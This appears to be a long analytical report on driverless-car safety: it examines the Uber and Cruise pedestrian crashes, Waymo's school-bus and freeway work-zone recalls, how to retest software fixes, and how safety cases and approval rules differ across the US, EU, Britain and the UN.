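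Uber's testing division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The recordings they did watch over about ten months showed 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

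Naming the driver first is debatable. An attentive driver, the Volvo's own automatic braking, or software that kept its record of Herzberg's movement could each have prevented her death. Uber controlled the braking and the software and was responsible for supervising the driver.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and restarted nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each car now carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and allowed for jaywalking, and the Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. When Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The test was fairly easy, since the engineers knew about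 the crash when they revised the software.

Tempe also replaced the bricks of a decorative path in the median with rocks. The path had looked like a walkway, despite signs against crossing there.

### San Francisco, October 2, 2023

The main evidence about the second crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering firm Exponent analyzed the technical causes.

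At 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. On the far side of the intersection, a woman started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car's impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
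| 4.7 before | She stops because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 mph |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking first | 17.6 mph |
| 0.78 before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 meters ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 after | The car stops | 0 |
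| 1.83 after | The car sets off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet | 0 |

The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled. Exponent's conclusion that the Cruise car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to that collision is hard to reconcile with the firm's own figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was traveling at 7.9 meters a second, about 23 meters from the point where it later hit her. If it had taken one second to respond and then braked moderately, at 4 meters per second squared, it would have stopped in 7.9 + 7.9² / (2 × 4), or about 16 meters.

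A human driver might well have hit her. Exponent allows two to three seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake. But fast reactions are supposed to be one of the advantages of a driverless car.

The software failed to predict the danger. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that it had forecast paths for the Nissan and the woman that could have led to a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they might hit each other. By the time she landed in the car's lane, only an instant braking command would have avoided her, and the car took another half second to send one.

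Koopman also criticizes the car for speeding up by 8 miles an hour while she was still crossing its lane. The software had correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. But California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks, and a slower car would have had more time to respond to what happened next.

### Why the car moved again

The car pulled over because of two errors. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software used inaccurate tracking data and misclassified the impact as a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software responded to the supposed side collision by pulling the car over in the outermost lane.

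The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so the software didn't accept the position as a proper stopping place. If the software had identified a frontal impact, or if the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Better recognition of people would not have fixed this, because Cruise's software treated anything it hit that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The company had therefore designed the car to move by itself after at least some collisions that might have injured someone.

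Pulling over normally reduces risk, but when someone is trapped under the car, every meter it moves adds to their injuries. The software needed to locate the woman before the car moved. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, the software had recently been tracking a person directly ahead, and a front wheel had run over something, but the software didn't connect these clues. The car stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

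The car would not have had to wait long for remote staff, who connected within five seconds of the impact, but it stood still for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait for remote assistance and not move until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath. This rule is sensible, but it would not have guaranteed the right decision, since Cruise at first classed the crash as a minor collision based on its remote staff's description.

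Stopping suddenly was the right response, and the car's mistake was to move again. One passage by Tandon and colleagues, however, appears to blame the sudden stop for the additional harm.

### What Cruise disclosed, and the end of its service

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager posted an internal message saying the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met regulators later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and staff didn't mention the dragging.

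Cruise was more open with some officials than with others. It discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport agencies, and it sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting. But Koopman notes that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped completely right after hitting the woman, even after senior members of the press team knew it had moved again.

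Engineers asked that day whether Cruise should ground its fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and another executive decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise said the order cited its failure to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct how their software responded to collisions. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business.

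Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead them. The law firm hadn't interviewed the regulators, and it couldn't be certain which video Cruise had shown the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

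### Comparing the failures

| Type of failure | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perception | The sensors detected Herzberg, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian | The software lost track of the woman after the Nissan hit her, then misjudged where the car had hit her |
| Prediction | Each new classification erased her past positions | The software didn't consider that the Nissan might hit her |
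| Planning | The software delayed braking, then didn't brake hard because it couldn't prevent the crash | The car sped up while she was in its lane, and later pulled over with her underneath |
| Human supervision | The test driver was watching her phone | Remote staff connected only after the car had started to pull over |
| Company practice | Uber ran the car without the Volvo's emergency braking and rarely checked on its drivers | Cruise let the car move after a collision without human approval, then failed to tell regulators about the dragging |

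The San Francisco evidence is less independent than the Tempe evidence. The NTSB relied on Uber for much of its data but could compare the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's own systems. Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on information from the company, and its published report has many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports Cruise commissioned present the company as favorably as possible. Even so, the reports contain enough detail for outsiders to challenge some of their conclusions.

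### From one crash to a rate

An investigation can reveal a fault that does not show up in crash counts. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and none of the other four involved hitting a pedestrian. A regulator could not have learned from that list that the software erased an object's history whenever its classification changed. Once investigators find such a fault, they know that every car with the same software has it.

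But a single crash reveals very little about how often the fault will hurt someone. The woman in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with a Cruise car in more than five million miles. One such injury in five million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. Vogt therefore had almost no evidence of how rare such crashes would be when he called this one an edge case.

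Investigators also start from crashes that did harm, so they don't see the times when the same fault did none. Earlier on the same trip, Uber's test driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and nothing happened. A company can look for such cases in its own records. Uber could have counted how often its software repeatedly reclassified an object near the car's path, and Cruise could have counted how often one of its cars moved within seconds of a collision.

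## Two software recalls followed by repeat incidents

Waymo recalled its driving software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses, and again in June 2026 because cars were driving into freeway work zones. The same kind of incident happened again after each software change. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus incidents or the latest work-zone incident, so its crash rates don't reflect them.

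### What a software recall means

When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, American law requires it to notify NHTSA and fix them free of charge. Owners of ordinary cars get a letter and take the car to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet and installs new software itself, so a recall mainly adds a public record of the defect and the remedy, and a duty to report progress. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the June recall, calls for eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones.

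Progress reports of this kind track how many vehicles have received the remedy. With software, the share can reach 100% within days, but that doesn't show that the new version works. NHTSA doesn't have to approve a remedy before a company releases it. If the agency later doubts that a remedy was adequate, it can open a recall query without first finding that the remedy failed. It then asks the company for information and may press for a new or wider recall.

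### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals are off. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) when it opened the first federal investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

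Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that manufacturers file for a recall. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped or slowed for a school bus sometimes wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path.

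Engineers identified the fault in October and installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. Waymo decided on the recall on December 2, so the recall didn't change anything in the cars. Waymo said when it announced the recall that the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The Austin school district disagreed in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). It had counted 19 violations by November 20, or 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. Five came after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that the updates were in place. In one of those five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

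Some cars may not have received the fix until November 17, so those five violations don't prove that it failed. The later violations are better evidence. By mid-January the total had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At the earlier rate, the roughly five weeks of school in between would have produced seven or eight violations. There were five, so the rate may have fallen slightly or not at all.

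In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation doesn't fit the videos, since many of the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. The district's transportation director also said that some cars approached buses without stopping. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had described, while the district counted 19 violations. Some violations may not have led to citations, but the difference, together with the videos, suggests that the cars failed in more than one way.

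### The parking-lot test

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. In a statement published in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" and had seen "material improvement" since its software update, but it gave no figures. The district's transportation director said two or three more violations followed.

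The data may still have been useful despite those violations, because engineers need time to turn recordings into new software. Light patterns matter for recognizing an active bus, but according to the recall report, the fault lay in what the software did after the car had responded to one. Waymo may therefore have suspected a recognition problem as well. A parking lot is a reasonable place to record lights from many angles, but it can't reproduce a bus half hidden by a truck or a row of drivers ignoring the stop arm.

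### A wrong answer from a remote agent

A violation on January 12, 2026, happened differently, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on a four-lane road in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

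An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus, whose stop arms were still extended. Four human drivers had already passed while the Waymo was stopped, another followed it, and no one was hit.

The car had acted correctly before it asked the agent, so the November fix could not have prevented this violation. Better training for agents would help, but a safer design would also keep the car from moving on a single "No" when its cameras detect flashing red lights on a bus. The delay would be short, since a school bus usually moves off within a minute or so.

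The NTSB later expanded its investigation to include a March 25 violation that also occurred while students were boarding, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

### Should the cars have stayed away from buses?

Education Week (2026) reported that school districts in both cities asked Waymo not to offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours. In Austin, those hours were 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, citing its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians.

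Koopman rejects that defense. He applies his "careful and competent" standard to each situation, so a good average doesn't excuse a clear-cut failure in one. He argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from its operational design domain (ODD) until it could handle them. For example, it could have routed cars around scheduled stops, or treated every stopped school bus as if it were loading.

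A full shutdown for eight hours a day would put some passengers in human-driven cars, which crash more often. Koopman's narrower measures avoid most of that added risk, and Waymo has not explained publicly why it couldn't use them. It did restrict its ODD when its cars drove into freeway work zones.

Koopman also compares Waymo's violation rate in Austin with that of the city's human drivers. Waymo had about 200 cars in the city and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, while he estimates about 1 per 100 for human-driven cars. But a taxi may spend ten times as many hours on the road as a private car, which would account for most of the difference.

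He also cites a district official who said that about 98% of drivers caught passing a bus were not caught again that semester. This doesn't show that people learn from a fine, because if only 1% of drivers get caught, very few would be caught twice even if they learned nothing. A better sign that enforcement works is that violations in the district fell from at least 10,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after it put cameras on its buses.

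### The federal query and the trouble with raw counts

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA counted happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is confidential. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

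Most incidents came after the fix, but this doesn't prove that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer and the fleet was growing. The fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled between October 2025 and February 2026. The following example uses mileages close to Waymo's, but the other numbers are invented. It assumes that the cars meet one stopped school bus with active signals every 2,000 miles.

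| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks of school | 8 | 30 |
| Miles per week | 2 million | 4 million |
| Encounters with active school buses | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| Violations | 16 | 30 |
| Violations per 1,000 encounters | 2 | 0.5 |

Here 65% of the violations come after the fix, even though the fix cut the rate per encounter by three quarters. Without it, the cars would have committed about 120 violations in the second period instead of 30. Raw counts can also make a fix look better than it is. In July they would fall to almost nothing regardless of the software, because the buses aren't running.

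NHTSA would still be right to open a query in this example. A recall remedy is supposed to remove the defect, and 30 more illegal passes would show that it hadn't.

Waymo's reply and NHTSA's count can both be true. If the November fix did little and later updates worked, most incidents would fall between November 17 and April. The claim about citations would be good evidence of a real improvement in Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have cameras. At one violation a week, about 20 school weeks without any would be almost impossible by chance. But the claim comes only from Waymo, and a lack of citations is much weaker evidence where buses have no cameras.

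### Freeway work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that on April 11 and 19, 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction zone. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognize the work zone or may have put more weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The company halted freeway rides again the next day. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that the halt could make trips longer.

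This time, Waymo filed the recall before the fix was ready. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began installing the new software on June 16. The update improved recognition of work zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo also did more to identify planned closures in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help. Cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

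On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another Waymo seemed to try to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a widely shared video of this second incident.

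The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. The ban covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other freeway markets, which Aguilar Prieto lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Those rides were still suspended on November 18, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

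Waymo emphasized that the incident on US 101 caused no injuries or collisions. That is a weak defense, since a construction crew behind a line of cones depends on drivers staying out. Three cars also made the same mistake in one place, as one would expect of a fleet that shares its software. It isn't clear whether they entered the construction zone because of one of the spring's errors or a different one.

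The ban has no end date. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

### Why a fix can pass its tests and miss variants

When programmers correct a hand-written rule, they can read the code to see which cases it covers. A learned system has no such rule to read, so engineers typically collect examples of the failure, add the correct behavior, retrain the network and test it. The correction carries over to situations the network treats as similar, but nobody can list those in advance. A network that has learned to wait for a bus straight ahead in daylight may not wait for one it approaches from a side street at dusk.

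A test can easily miss such a gap. Suppose 2% of encounters are of an unusual kind and the corrected software fails in half of them, or 1% of all encounters. A test with 50 randomly chosen encounters has a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding no failure. With 300 encounters, the chance falls to 5%. If the engineers test only on replays of the original incidents, they may never find the gap, however many times they repeat the test.

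The same violation can also have several causes. To handle a school bus correctly, the car must recognize the bus, detect that its signals are active, stop in time and stay stopped. If the car requests help, it also needs a correct answer. Waymo's November fix dealt mainly with staying stopped, although the release included other changes to behavior around school buses. The January violation came from a wrong answer to such a request, and the cars that never slowed down must have failed at an earlier step.

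The school-bus fault shows how hard it is to limit the effects of a software change. The feature for not blocking other vehicles had caused no known problem of this kind until engineers changed the prediction software. Koopman suspects that the fault came from a move to end-to-end learning, which he expects to improve ordinary driving but make rare errors harder to correct. The recall report mentions a new prediction method, which is consistent with his suspicion but doesn't confirm it.

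### What a convincing retest would contain

A convincing retest would use situations the engineers never saw while making the fix. The testers should hold back whole categories, such as every bus from one manufacturer, every approach from a side street or every incident in Atlanta, because a random tenth of the recordings would closely resemble the rest. Better still, someone outside the company would choose the categories. The Austin district could stage encounters without telling Waymo the details in advance, using dummies instead of children. For work zones, testers could vary the spacing of the cones, leave out a sign or add a police car. The test should also include the remote agents. Testers could show them buses with and without active signals and time their answers.

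Waymo would also have to check for new faults. A car that has learned never to move near a school bus might block an ambulance, or wait behind a parked bus with no driver. A car that gives work zones priority over other hazards might brake hard on an open freeway because of a few stray cones, or be slower to avoid debris. The release that caused the school-bus violations was an update to something else, so Waymo should run the school-bus and work-zone tests on every later release.

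The last element is the rate of failure per encounter on the road, before and after the fix. Waymo's cars record what they pass, so the company could search its logs for every stopped school bus with active signals instead of waiting for a citation. It could also have compared how cars with and without the fix performed in the same city during the 12 days in November 2025 when only part of the fleet had been updated.

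If the cars meet 2,000 active school buses a week, as in the example, they would have 15,000 encounters in less than two months of school. If none involved a violation, the rule of three would put the violation rate below 0.2 per 1,000 encounters with 95% confidence, a tenth of the example's original rate.

Work zones are harder to test while the cars are off the freeways, but the ban doesn't appear to cover California's separate permit for testing with a safety driver. If 20 cars with safety drivers each passed five work zones a night, they would pass 3,000 in a month. If the software didn't try to enter any of them, that would put the rate below one in 1,000. That rate might still be too high for a large fleet. If Waymo's cars passed 5,000 work zones a day, at one in 1,000, five cars a day would drive in among construction crews.

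## Safety cases and approval rules

Even a perfect retest around school buses would cover only one of the things a driverless car must do well. Someone has to decide whether all the evidence together justifies putting the car on the road, and engineers usually organize that decision as a safety case. A safety case starts with a top claim about where and how the car may operate, divides it into subclaims and supports each one with evidence. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, adds that the case must include an argument for why the evidence, taken together, is complete enough to support the claim.

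### A small example: rain at night

Suppose a company already runs taxis on dry nights and wants to claim that "this car may carry passengers in rain at night". It first has to make the claim precise, for instance by limiting it to moderate rain, mapped streets and speeds up to 13 meters a second (29 miles an hour). The figures in this example are invented.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt the company must answer |
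|---|---|---|
| The car detects people at least 40 meters away | 300 track runs in the dark under sprinklers, with no misses | Real rain brings dirty lenses, headlight glare and people in dark coats |
| It can stop within that distance | Braking tests on wet asphalt | Tires wear, and water collects in dips |
| It recognizes heavier rain and stops somewhere safe | Simulated cloudbursts and deliberately blocked sensors | A storm could stop the whole fleet at once |
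| It has no more injury crashes than human drivers | 300,000 wet night miles with a safety driver and no injury crash | That is too few miles, and the driver may have prevented crashes |
| The company will notice if it is wrong | Daily review of near misses, and a manager who can halt the service | Senior executives may overrule that manager |

The subclaims about detecting people and stopping depend on each other. A car moving at 13 meters per second that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 meters per second squared travels 6.5 meters before braking and 21.1 meters while braking, or about 27.6 meters in total. That fits within 40 meters. But if an assessor finds that the car detects a person in a dark coat only at 25 meters, the company must improve the sensors or have the car drive more slowly in the rain. At 11 meters per second, the car stops in 20.6 meters.

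The road miles prove little by themselves. By the rule of three, 300,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 10 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million. The case therefore relies heavily on the other evidence. Doubts about the subclaims also accumulate. If each of the five has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

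A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to overlook doubts that would weaken the case, so an outside assessor should be free to add them.

### Four technical standards

Four standards guide this work. ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. The worst hazards get the strictest development requirements. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera can't make out a dark coat. It requires engineers to look for the conditions that trigger these hazards.

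ISO 34502 provides a method for choosing and running test scenarios. UL 4600, whose lead author was Koopman, covers the safety case as a whole. It lists the topics and pitfalls a case must address, but sets no minimum standard for how well the car must drive.

According to Kröger and Brettin, engineers generally treat compliance with such standards, notably ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as meeting the state of the art. Liu and colleagues object that the standards focus on the vehicle's own functions and neglect its effect on surrounding traffic. A car with no faults could still brake in a way that causes a rear-end crash. The objection applies least to UL 4600, because a safety case can include the traffic tests that Liu and colleagues propose.

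### What Waymo and Tesla have published

Waymo has published its method for determining that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Liu and colleagues describe the method's three groups of hazards: architectural, behavioral and in-service operational. A brake computer with no backup would presumably be an architectural hazard, and an illegal pass of a school bus a behavioral one. The backlog of remote-help requests during San Francisco's blackout looks like an operational hazard.

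Liu and colleagues found that Waymo, Cruise and the trucking company Aurora disclosed limited information, with the details of their testing largely inaccessible. Outsiders can learn what kinds of hazard Waymo considers, but can't check how many tests it ran or how narrowly a release passed. Waymo's internal checks didn't stop the September 2025 release that made its cars pass school buses. The full safety case might show whether Waymo overlooked that hazard or relied on weak evidence.

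The review by Liu and colleagues mentions no comparable document from Tesla, though Tesla may still have a safety case. Most of Tesla's public evidence consists of mileage totals, crash comparisons for supervised driving and federal crash reports, some of which are redacted.

### Who decides, and when

Governments differ on whether anyone outside the company must examine such evidence before the car carries passengers.

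| | Approval and testing | Software updates | When the car can't continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal rules) | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself, with no driving test for the software | No prior approval, but a recall if there is a safety defect | No specific requirement |
| European Union | An authority audits the company and tests the car | The update process must comply with UN Regulation No. 156 | The car must stop safely by itself |
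| Britain | The government authorizes cars that can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring them | The company must keep the car up to that standard | The car must cope if a person fails to take over |
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | Audits, a safety case, and simulation, track and road tests | The company must manage safety throughout the system's life | The car must reach a "mitigated risk condition" if nobody takes over |

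### American self-certification

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective, and that no federal regulation yet covers automated driving systems as such. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add their own permits, which is how California banned Waymo from its freeways.

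This approach lets companies repair faults quickly. Waymo installed its school-bus fix across the fleet in 12 days without waiting for approval, but it had also released the faulty software without approval.

The system also depends on good crash data. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its crash-reporting requirement for three years with a lighter burden on companies. It is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and behavior after a crash, according to a summary published by GlobalAutoRegs. The public can comment until July 31, 2027, so the final guidance may not come soon.

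### Cars without steering wheels or pedals

Many federal standards assume that a car has a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a study of how 81 of them apply to unusual designs, particularly automated ones. A manufacturer whose car can't meet a standard may apply for an exemption.

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose car has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. The exemption lets it charge for rides once it has state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

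ABC News gives the limit as 2,500 vehicles over two years, but *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) gives it as 2,500 a year. The yearly figure fits better with federal law, which generally caps such exemptions at 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

In June, NHTSA also proposed a rule to allow robotaxis without brake pedals. The rule was still pending when the agency approved the Zoox exemption. Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab met the standards, and NHTSA is now reviewing that certification.

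Permission to leave out manual controls doesn't show that the software drives well. Leaving them out removes a way to deal with a stopped car, such as the one responders in Austin steered by hand out of an ambulance's way.

### European type approval

In the EU, a national authority must approve a type of driverless car before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires evidence from ordinary driving, critical situations and equipment failures. The authority audits the company's safety management, checks whether its simulations are credible and tests the car in the most relevant scenarios. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety after approval.

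Some of the requirements are numerical. When a vehicle or cyclist cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is at least

v / (2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

where v is the closing speed in meters per second and 6 is the assumed braking in meters per second squared. The extra quarter of a second allows for the delay before full braking. In the earlier example, the car is closing on the cyclist at 8 meters a second and is 9 meters behind her when she swings out around the van. That leaves 1.1 seconds, more than the formula's 0.9, so the car would have to avoid her. The rule applies only if she was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

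The rule for hidden pedestrians is less satisfactory. If someone steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must reduce its speed by at least 20 kilometers an hour before impact. The Waymo that hit the girl in Santa Monica slowed from about 27 kilometers an hour to under 10, so it might have narrowly failed. A car that slowed from 50 to 30 would pass, even though it would hit a pedestrian at least three times as fast as the Waymo did. The regulation also requires cars to anticipate hidden pedestrians, but gives no number for how much they should slow down in advance.

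The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate. Demonstrating this with test driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need five and a half years to drive that many hours.

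That fleet size is realistic, because the EU has limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, the European Commission prepared to lift the limit for cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometers an hour. Europe has therefore not yet applied its stricter approval process to a fleet as large as Waymo's.

The European rules on software and fallback address some problems that American investigators have faced. The car's log must identify the software version for each recorded event, which would help researchers compare releases. A car that people can also drive may switch between human and automated control only at a standstill, which rules out hurried takeovers at speed. Remote operators may confirm a maneuver but may not drive the car, so the rules wouldn't allow Tesla's practice of steering stuck taxis from an office.

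### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles with two aims. Authorized cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make the roads safer overall. A car that is safer than today's average driver could make the roads safer without being as safe as a careful and competent one.

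The Act leaves much of the technical detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold certain safety information from regulators. That could deter other companies from leaving out important facts, as Cruise did when it failed to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

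### The UN regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved identical rules for self-driving cars under two treaties, the 1958 and 1998 agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the 1958 agreement has 62 parties, and a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

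The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on July 30. The regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. Every party that voted supported it, so it will very probably take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News expected this to happen in about a month, but the formal notice allows more time for objections.

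The new UN regulation won't automatically change American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process, and to give notice if it decides it can't adopt the rules. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the rules into its own regulations.

The draft that Sidley analyzed requires a safety case, audits, in-service monitoring and a data recorder. Its rules are general (for example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision") and set no numerical thresholds. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes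 approval depend on how skeptical each country's assessors are.

Automated driving systems are to be compared with a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to apply this standard, with no approach presumed better than another. One company might model an attentive driver's reactions, while another might also consider how much that driver would slow down near a school, so the same car could pass by one method and fail by the other.

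*The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the security company AUTOCRYPT, distinguishes systems that rely on a person as a fallback from those that don't. A car that relies on a person must check that they are ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if they don't respond. Countries are still discussing what should happen after such a stop.

Regulators are also discussing learned software. In October, Japan pointed out that investigators may struggle to reproduce an end-to-end system's behavior or trace the cause of a crash. A Dutch proposal would regulate AI through companies' internal processes, without requiring new approval for each model update. That would be practical for fleets that update often, but Waymo's school-bus fault shows how much one update can change.

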